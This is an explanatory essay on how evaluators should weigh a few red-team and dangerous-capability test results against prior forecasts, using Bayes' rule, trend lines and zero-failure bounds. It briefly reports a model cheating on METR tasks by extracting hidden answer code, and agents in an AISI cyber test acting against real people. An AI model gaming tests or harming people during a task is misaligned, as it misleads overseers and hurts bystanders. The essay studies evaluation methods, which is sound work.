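# How far early red-team results should change estimates of dangerous AI capability

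## The evaluator's problem: a forecast and a handful of tests

A pre-deployment evaluation for dangerous capabilities is a round of tests on an AI model before its release. Evaluators check whether the model could do serious harm or help somebody else do it, for example by breaking into computer networks, guiding work on a biological weapon, or automating AI research faster than people can supervise. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such testing as the dominant method of analysing the risks of general-purpose AI. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

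Evaluators usually have a forecast of what a new model can do before they test it, and they should. They have usually tested its predecessors and know roughly how fast models have been improving. The first test results are usually few, and they sometimes differ from the forecast. The evaluator's problem is to decide how far a handful of results should change the forecast.

### Who does the testing

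The developer does much of the testing. A system card is the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, covers a set of pre-deployment evaluations area by area. Companies often judge the results against thresholds set in advance. OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and has added corresponding safeguards, but it places none of them at that level for AI self-improvement.

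Outside groups check part of this work. METR, a non-profit, evaluates how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It accepts no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies supply access and tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, by which developers meter its use). The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body set up in November 2023. According to the UK government, its job is to test leading systems independently, before and after deployment.

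AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how news broke in September 2026 that the White House had asked the leading companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The American government's own tests of hacking ability are also voluntary. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported their details as settled in August. An outside evaluator can ask for a larger sample but usually cannot require a company to provide one.

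Some tests are routine, with a script putting the same questions or tasks to each model and scoring the answers. A red team is a group of people who play the attacker and try, by whatever means they can think of, to get the model to do what it should not. techUK (2024), a British trade association, listed attempts to break a model's safeguards among AISI's early methods, along with studies of how much a model helps a would-be wrongdoer and tests of agents, which are systems that use tools and act partly on their own. Skilled attackers usually find a weakness if they have enough time. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. So a red team that stops after two days may find nothing wrong with a model that it would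 have broken in the third week.

Breaking safeguards is one part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Elicitation also includes better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), repeated attempts and a larger computing budget. According to one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the purpose is to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". A model that refuses a request or misuses an unfamiliar tool may still be able to do the task.

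### Why the first sample is small

The obvious limit on testing is time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks. According to a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and some spot checks, METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with GPT-5, and AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to offer any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take a long time to develop.

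Short access also makes the tests worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) or re-run tests that failed. Running the same hasty test more times would enlarge the sample but would not improve the poor elicitation.

Cost also limits how many tests evaluators can run. Asking a multiple-choice question a thousand times costs little, but a single simulated attack on a whole corporate network can use up to 100 million tokens. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts at such an attack. Some tests are also hazardous. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations, which had internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, had taken sustained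 action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and did not announce that most evaluation work could resume until 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Finally, evaluators often test a different model from the one the public will get. They typically receive a checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training, and the developer keeps changing the model afterwards. Earlier access gives evaluators more time to test, but Charnock and colleagues note that over 20 business days the model may change so much that the results no longer describe it.

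SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested two unfinished checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and its report gives a fair picture of what a week of testing yields. The question-and-answer tests went well. The newer checkpoint averaged 52.0% over at least ten passes on a 322-question virology test, higher than every human expert who had taken it. Three specialists also spent about 22 hours in conversation with the models. SecureBio ran each of nine protein-design agent tasks at least 20 times, but the model refused so often that the few remaining runs supported hardly any conclusions. In one task, the model said in every run that it was refusing, but often gave much of the answer anyway. A sample of 20 runs can shrink to two or three usable ones, and evaluators may disagree about which ones are usable.

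### The rate, the capability and the risk

The success rate in the test, the capability of the model, and the risk in the world are different quantities that are easy to confuse.

The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under one set-up and one scoring rule. Changing the rule can change the figure greatly even when the model stays the same. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Scoring cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, scoring it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers a robust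 measurement of the model's capabilities.

Capability is what a model can do when someone competent tries to get the best performance from it. Nobody observes this directly. A genuine success sets a lower bound on capability, but Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current methods can never establish an upper bound, because new scaffolding or further training might turn failures into successes. They conclude that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. How much evidence it provides must depend on how hard the evaluators tried.

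Risk is the likelihood and size of actual harm. It depends on the model's capability, but also on who can use it, what defences are in place and whether anybody tries to cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that completing a task in a test is little evidence of when a system will attempt it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment allows the harm to follow. Sceptics of the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, whose case Epoch AI describes, point out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence about risk, but very little about what either model can do.

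An evaluator who concludes that a model is safe because it failed their tests is making two inferences, first from its success rate on the tests to its capability, and then from its capability to the risk it poses. The evaluator needs to justify both.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard way to combine a forecast with a test result is Bayes' rule, and its simplest version uses odds. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The rule is:

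posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the evaluator's belief before seeing the new test results, and the posterior is that belief updated on them. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is not. The odds of danger rise if the ratio is above 1 and fall if it is below 1.

Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model can carry out a certain attack at 25%. A model with the ability would pass a test for it 80% of the time. A model without it would pass 10% of the time, perhaps because the answer had leaked into its training data. The model takes the test once and fails. A capable model fails with probability 0.2 and an incapable one with probability 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. The prior odds of 1 to 3 (0.33) become posterior odds of about 0.074, which is a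 probability of roughly 7%. If the model had passed, the ratio would have been 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and the probability would have risen to about 73%.

The multiplication is easy, but it is harder to justify the 25% and the assumption that a capable model would pass this test, with this week's prompts, four times out of five.

Evaluators already do something like this, mostly without writing down the numbers. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was on the expected trendline in automated AI research and added that METR's outside testing was consistent with this. In November 2025 METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model on-trend. It may well have been, but a range that wide is consistent with many different forecasts, so it only mildly supports any one of them. When the time-horizon measurement broke down for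 GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, a conclusion that relied heavily on the prior.

### Twenty failures

Suppose a developer has a new model and a large set of hard attack tasks. Based on earlier models, its forecasters expect the new one to solve 20% of the tasks. That is twice the developer's level of concern, which is 10%. If the true rate is higher than 10%, the developer will not release the model without stronger safeguards.

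The red team has a few days to test a checkpoint. It draws 20 tasks at random from the set and gives the model one attempt at each, and the model fails all 20.

The measured rate is zero, the forecast was 20%, and the decision threshold lies between them. The forecasters gave a single number without saying how sure of it they were, and nobody has established how often this red team, with these prompts and tools, would succeed with a model that really could solve a fifth of the tasks.

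One error is to drop a sound forecast after a few failures. The team reports "0 of 20", someone more senior reads it as "cannot do it", and the company then ignores the record of all the earlier models. This is tempting because a test result seems more factual than a forecast, and because a release date is usually close. If the forecast was right, the company ships a model that solves one in five hard attack tasks, with safeguards meant for a much weaker model.

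The opposite error is to cling to a forecast that the tests have refuted. A team can explain away every failure by saying that the prompts were poor, the checkpoint was unfinished, or the model was refusing. Any of these may be true, and refusals did occur in the SecureBio tests. But a team that would offer the same excuses after 200 failures as after 20 is no longer testing its forecast. It will hold back harmless models, spend its few days of access on the wrong dangers, and find that fewer people listen when it next raises an alarm.

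## Where the prior estimate comes from and how much it is worth

The forecasters who expected the new model to solve 20% of the attack tasks could have extended a trend line, fitted a curve to benchmark scores, started from the previous model's results or asked a panel of experts. To forecast harm as well, they could have built a risk model, which sets out the steps between what an AI can do and the damage somebody does with it. Most of these methods now have a public record of errors, and the size of those errors is the best guide to how much weight a forecast deserves.

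### Trend lines

Most trend forecasts of AI capability start from time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how these are measured. METR times professionals on each task, has the model attempt it six times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Plotting horizons against release dates gives a doubling time, which forecasters can use to project future horizons.

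AISI applies the same idea to hacking tasks, with an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 it estimated the horizon's doubling time at eight months, a figure also given in its trends report. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

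AISI had tested the 4.7-month figure by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. So no single past model was responsible for the trend, but the next model might still not follow it. AISI had only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite could hardly measure how far above the trend the model was.

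The slope of a trend is usually more reliable than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human timings were consistently too long or too short, by as much as people's times differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, a shift of that size equals more than five months of progress.

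To use a horizon as a prior for the red team's tasks, the forecasters need to convert it into a solve rate. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, a model with a 50% horizon of h solves tasks of length t with probability

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, which makes β about 0.8. A model with that curve solves 20% of tasks that are about 5.5 times as long as its horizon. If the forecasters set the horizon one doubling too low, the true solve rate is about 30%. If they set it one doubling too high, the rate is about 12%. If they set it two doublings too low, the rate is above 40%.

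Errors of two doublings do happen. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress seemed faster. The 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Five weeks later METR reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

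The evidence for that revision was noisy, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra gave more weight to the model's results on long tasks. The model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. It may never be possible to score the forecast exactly, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks and got no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

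Some forecasts in 2025 erred the other way. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) could bring 50% horizons of eight hours by August of that year. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that progress had sped up by only about half. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the scenario *AI 2027* required a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark the following February, about half a year later than the reinforcement learning arguments had suggested, so a forecaster who had learned from 2025 to discount bold predictions would have done badly in 2026.

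### Scaling fits and smaller models

A scaling fit relates benchmark scores to the computing power used to train a model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted such curves using thousands of models and estimated the score that 98% of models fall below for each amount of computing power. This score is also a sensible target for danger forecasts, because an attacker will use the best version of a model they can get.

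They fitted the curves to one period's models and checked them against the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a good record on an easy version of the problem, because the periods were only months apart and the check left out models that used more computing than the earlier ones had. Forecasting a new frontier model usually requires extrapolating to a model of the kind left out. Knowing the amount of computing reduced the average calibration error from 3.6 to 2.2 percentage points, a smaller improvement than one might expect.

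Mathematics was the main exception. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on hard maths problems, compared with 15% to 52% on a test that mostly requires knowledge. Hacking is probably more like mathematics, because it takes many steps of reasoning and a program can check the result, which makes it easy to train on.

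Smaller models can also show how a capability appears during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small language models on an artificial language and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. Howe did this by watching for an internal component that forms before the ability appears. The predictions could be made about 15% of the training run in advance, and the predicted intervals were right for all 15 runs held out for testing. But Howe knew which precursor to look for, and nobody has published one for breaking into a corporate network.

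### The previous model

The simplest prior is that a new model will do slightly better than the last one. This works poorly for tasks that require a long chain of successes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12, and quotes AISI's chief executive, who had expected the network to hold for a lot longer.

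Arithmetic helps explain these jumps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as one of AISI's earlier ranges does, and a model must get every step right. With an 80% chance of success at each step, the model completes the attack less than once in a thousand attempts. With 95% it succeeds 19% of the time, and with 98% more than half the time. These figures are rough, because real steps are not independent and models can retry. But two models with a full-solve rate of zero can still differ greatly in capability, so the average number of steps completed is a better basis for a forecast than the full-solve rate.

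The prior estimate for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, can be based on a closed model from some months earlier instead of a predecessor. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. The gap had previously been six to ten months, so a forecaster who relied on the old gap would have set the prior estimate too low.

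### Expert panels and risk models

When there is no good trend to extend, forecasters ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

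The panel also forecast when that would happen, and the median answer was after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median forecast was at least five years too late, even though someone could have run the test on the models available at the time.

This error does not show that the panel was wrong about the risk. A few years of history are too short to check an estimate of 0.3% or 1.5%, and a person may know a great deal about epidemics while following AI only loosely. By the panel's own estimates, the median expert should have moved to 1.5% when the o3 result came out, or lower if safeguards were in place. The panel's estimate fell back to 0.4% with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. An evaluator can reasonably keep a panel's conditional estimate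 but test whether AI has reached the capability instead of relying on the panel's predicted date.

Individual experts also change their minds quickly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", so other people have little reason to treat them as more stable than that.

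Risk models split a large judgement into smaller ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm when it does. For cyber attacks without AI, they first estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage in dollars. Experts then judge how each number would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score. A computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

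Suppose 50 groups each make ten attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The expected damage is $4 million a year. If an AI model doubles the chance of getting through one stage and changes nothing else, the expected damage doubles to $8 million. The calculation shows which number people disagree about, but not whether that number is right. If each of the four inputs is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of four. If all four errors run in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of sixteen. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to validate such risk models. For now, these models are more useful for deciding what to test than for supplying a firm prior.

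### Turning a forecast into a distribution

To combine an estimate such as 20% with test results, we need to know how uncertain the estimate is. For a solve rate, the convenient way to express that uncertainty is a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Its mean is a/(a+b), and the sum m = a + b is the prior strength. In effect, the estimate counts as m earlier test results, of which a were successes.

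The variance of a Beta distribution with mean μ is μ(1−μ)/(m+1). If s is the typical size of the forecasters' past errors, the evaluator can set this variance equal to s² and solve for m:

m = μ(1−μ)/s² − 1

Suppose the developer's forecasters have predicted solve rates for five earlier models and missed by 5, 8, 10, 15 and 18 percentage points. Squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root gives about 12 points, so s = 0.12. With μ = 0.20, the formula gives 0.16/0.0144 − 1, or about 10 results. Splitting these 20 to 80 gives Beta(2,8).

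This distribution puts a 77% probability on a solve rate above 10%, the developer's level of concern. When a and b are whole numbers, this can be checked by hand, because the probability that the rate exceeds x equals the probability of at most a − 1 successes in a + b − 1 attempts that each succeed with probability x. Here that means no successes or one success in nine attempts at 10% each. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 38.7%, for a total of 77%.

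The same forecast of 20% can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the record behind it:

| Typical past error (s) | Prior strength (m) | Probability that the solve rate is above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 43 | 97% |
| 0.12 | 10 | 77% |
| 0.20 | 3 | 57% |

The weak point is s, because it is calculated from only five past errors. The true typical error could easily be 8 points, which would make m about 24, or 16 points, which would make m about 5. Evaluators should also measure the errors against the best later estimate of what each model could do, because if the first week's test results were too low, comparing against them would make an accurate forecast look wrong. If past forecasts were mostly too low, it is better to raise μ first and then calculate s from the remaining errors, because a larger s adds uncertainty equally in both directions.

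### Forecasts that share their data

Agreement among several forecasts can make an evaluator overconfident in the prior. The estimated doubling times for hacking ability are close to one another. AISI's estimate is 4.7 months, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) gives roughly five months, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports 5.7 months since 2024 from the firm Lyptus Research. For software tasks, AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results.

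But all of these estimates measure difficulty by human working time, and the cyber studies outside AISI took their method from METR. They also rely on many of the same companies' models. Forecasts of broader milestones have even more in common, because they draw on METR's data. Cotra started from METR's horizons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because it had switched to METR's revised data. If METR's timings are off, or the trend does not continue, all of these forecasts will be wrong at once.

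Treating correlated forecasts as independent overstates the strength of the prior. If n forecasts have the same typical error s, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average is s²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. If four forecasts of 20%, each with s = 0.12, were independent, the error of their average would be 0.06 and the prior strength would be 43. With a correlation of 0.7, the strength is about 13. The three extra forecasts then add the equivalent of three test results, rather than the 33 they would add if independent. With so few past cases, ρ is mostly a judgement, but it is certainly not zero for forecasts built on the same dataset.

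### When the training method changes

Past errors help predict the next error only if developers keep building models in roughly the same way. After revising its tasks, METR (2026) still found a long-run doubling time of 196 days, but that trend starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and progress has been faster since 2024. AISI starts its trend in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Starting later makes the data more relevant but leaves fewer models to fit the trend to.

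Howe saw a small version of the problem in separate experiments on small networks. Howe had tuned a monitor to give few false alarms under the usual training recipe. When the recipe changed, the monitor no longer gave advance warning, because the change disrupted the signals it relied on. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a new kind of training recipe could let models achieve more with the same amount of computing.

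It is hard to know in advance which changes will matter. Developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning by August 2025, but the very large jump some people expected did not come. *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the faster pace would ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported rapid improvement and increasing difficulty in measuring it.

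An evaluator who learns that a model comes from a new training method should trust the old forecast less. But raising s, the obvious way to do this, can lower the probability of a dangerous solve rate. In the table, with the mean fixed at 20%, raising s from 0.12 to 0.20 lowers that probability from 77% to 57%. This is the wrong direction if the worry is that the new method has made the model much more capable.

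A mixture of two distributions avoids this. Suppose the evaluators give a 75% chance that the old record still applies, for which they keep Beta(2,8), and a 25% chance that ability has jumped, for which they use Beta(5,5), centered on a solve rate of around 50%. The expected solve rate rises to 27.5%, and the probability that it exceeds 10% rises to 83%. The 25% is a guess, but evaluators can improve it before the red team begins by checking how far the new model departs from its trend on cheap, harmless benchmarks.

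## What one failed or successful test can prove

The red team's model failed all 20 attack tasks. To work out what that proves, an evaluator has to ask how often a dangerous model would fail all 20, and how often an acceptable one would. Let q1 be the chance that a single trial finds the problem in a dangerous model, and q0 the chance that it appears to find the problem in an acceptable one. A dangerous model gets through one trial with probability 1 − q1. If the trials are independent, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − q1)^n, and an acceptable model does so with probability (1 − q0)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a null result:

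likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Suppose a dangerous model solves 20% of these tasks and an acceptable one solves 5%. The likelihood ratio for 20 failures is then (0.80 / 0.95)^20, or about 0.032, which divides the odds of danger by about 31. But if the red team's prompts and tools elicit only a quarter of any model's ability, the success rates fall to 5% and 1.25%, and the ratio is 0.46. After 20 failures, an evaluator who started at a 75% chance of danger would end at 9% in the first case and 58% in the second.

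Medical reviewers have the same problem with drug trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long. These questions are about q1 and n, and AI developers often publish neither. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

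### The rule of three

An evaluator who does not want to specify two hypotheses can ask how high the true success rate could be, given that no attempt succeeded. The usual answer is the rate p at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons who reported operations without complications use this "rule of three" for samples above 30. For a sample of 20, the rule gives 15%, slightly more than the exact 13.9%.

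Taken at face value, the red team's record is hard to reconcile with the forecast, because a model with a 20% chance of solving each task would fail all 20 only about 1% of the time. But the developer's level of concern was 10%, and a model at that level would fail all 20 tasks 12% of the time. It would take 29 failures in a row to bring the upper bound on the success rate below 10%. The tolerance matters as much as the record, since *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) also reported 0 events in 20 trials, in a check for false alarms, and counted this as a pass because the tolerance set in advance was 20%.

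The upper bound is a poor best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. That is twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, but 167 scans without a serious reaction don't show that the new agent is that much more dangerous. With a prior based on the old agent's record, they arrived at an average risk of 0.022%.

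The rule also assumes that the team chose n before it started testing. In practice, testers look at results as they arrive, fix what they find and stop when the results look clean. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, point out that checking an ordinary bound repeatedly in this way voids its guarantee. They derived a bound that holds however often the developer checks it. It limits the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, so it suits agents that can fail in ways no one has listed. On records of real coding sessions, their bound was still tighter than a standard one that allows only a single check.

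### What a clean run of 520 prompts proves

Kaur applies the null-result formula to benchmarks of harmful requests, including AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. If a dangerous model would answer 0.1% of such prompts harmfully and an acceptable model 0.05%, a run with no harmful answers has a likelihood ratio of (0.999 / 0.9995)^520, or 0.77. An evaluator who thought the two equally likely would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 44%.

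Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds, so this run carries 0.38 bits. The most that one result can shift the odds under a fixed testing budget is its "evidential ceiling". Re-scoring or re-aggregating the same answers cannot raise it. For a clean run, the ceiling depends heavily on how common the harm would be in a dangerous model, as these figures from Kaur show:

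| Harm rate in a dangerous model | Chance of a clean run, 520 prompts | Chance of a clean run, 2,100 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds 10-fold | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | almost 0 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur calls the chance that a dangerous model has a clean run "false certification". The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for detecting harms that occur at a rate of 1% but far too few for harms at 0.01%. A laboratory whose model has a clean run on AdvBench can claim a tenfold shift for a harm with a 1% rate, but for a harm at 0.01% it can claim only that the rate is probably below 0.57%, or one in 174. How large a shift a release decision needs depends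 on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

The last two columns compare the dangerous model with one that has half its harm rate, and those two are hard to tell apart. If an acceptable model would never produce the harm, the tenfold shift at a 1% harm rate would take 230 clean prompts instead of 458. The other numbers would also fall by about half, but rare harms would still take too many prompts to test for.

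A clean run is also weak evidence about prompts unlike those in the test. Kaur found that benchmark prompts had a similarity score of 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with 9,089 real user requests. Evaluators worry more about attackers than ordinary users, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can say how well the benchmarks represent them.

A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can replace thousands of prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would find the problem in 90% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm on 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, that result is 0.11 times as likely for a dangerous model as for an acceptable one (0.1 / 0.9). This gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would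 also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together provide only 2.92 bits. If it would succeed against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why a high attack success rate, the figure red teams most often quote, is not enough to determine how much evidence a failed attack provides.

### Whether a clean run can outweigh an observed harm

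Kaur also defends benchmarks by claiming that, when a harm is common enough, a clean run is stronger evidence than one observed harm. With 520 prompts, a dangerous rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, a clean run provides 3.78 bits of evidence and a run with exactly one harm provides 2.77.

The arithmetic is right, but both results point the same way. A dangerous model should produce about five harms in 520 prompts and an acceptable model two or three, so a run with only one harm looks more like the acceptable model. The likelihood ratio for exactly one harm is:

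(q1 / q0) × [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^(n−1)

Here the likelihood ratio for one harm is 2 × 0.073, or about 0.15, so one harm cuts the odds of danger nearly sevenfold. A clean run cuts them nearly 14-fold. Kaur acknowledges that above a certain rate one harm favours the safer hypothesis, but the abstract describes the clean sheet as "outweighing a single reproduced failure", which suggests that the two results point in opposite directions.

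With 520 prompts, one harm raises the odds of danger only if the dangerous rate is below about 0.27%. Below 0.13%, one harm shifts the odds more than a clean run does. Between those rates, a clean run shifts them more, but it at most halves them. At a rate of 0.2%, for example, a clean run multiplies the odds by 0.59 and one harm multiplies them by 1.19, and few release decisions would depend on a change of either size.

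A developer should not take the claim as a reason to discount a harm it has seen. When the dangerous rate of harmful answers is twice the acceptable rate, replacing one harmless answer with a harmful one doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, regardless of the other results in the run.

### What counts as one trial

All of these calculations need a count of independent trials, and it is easy to count too many. An expert attacker tries something, reads the answer and adjusts the next attempt. Kaur argues that a hundred such probes make up one trial, because each depends on the ones before it. A second trial requires starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed. If all hundred probes fail, counting them as 100 trials gives an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate, while counting them as one trial gives 95%.

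Laboratories can also confuse the failure rate per prompt with the rate per answer. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, that the model had given an answer more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. These results support a rate of between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt, but users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the rate per answer from what Anthropic published.

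Related prompts cause a similar problem. Benchmark writers often produce dozens of variants from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (c − 1)ρ

where c is the number of prompts in each cluster. The intra-class correlation, ρ, is the share of all the variation in results that lies between clusters, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

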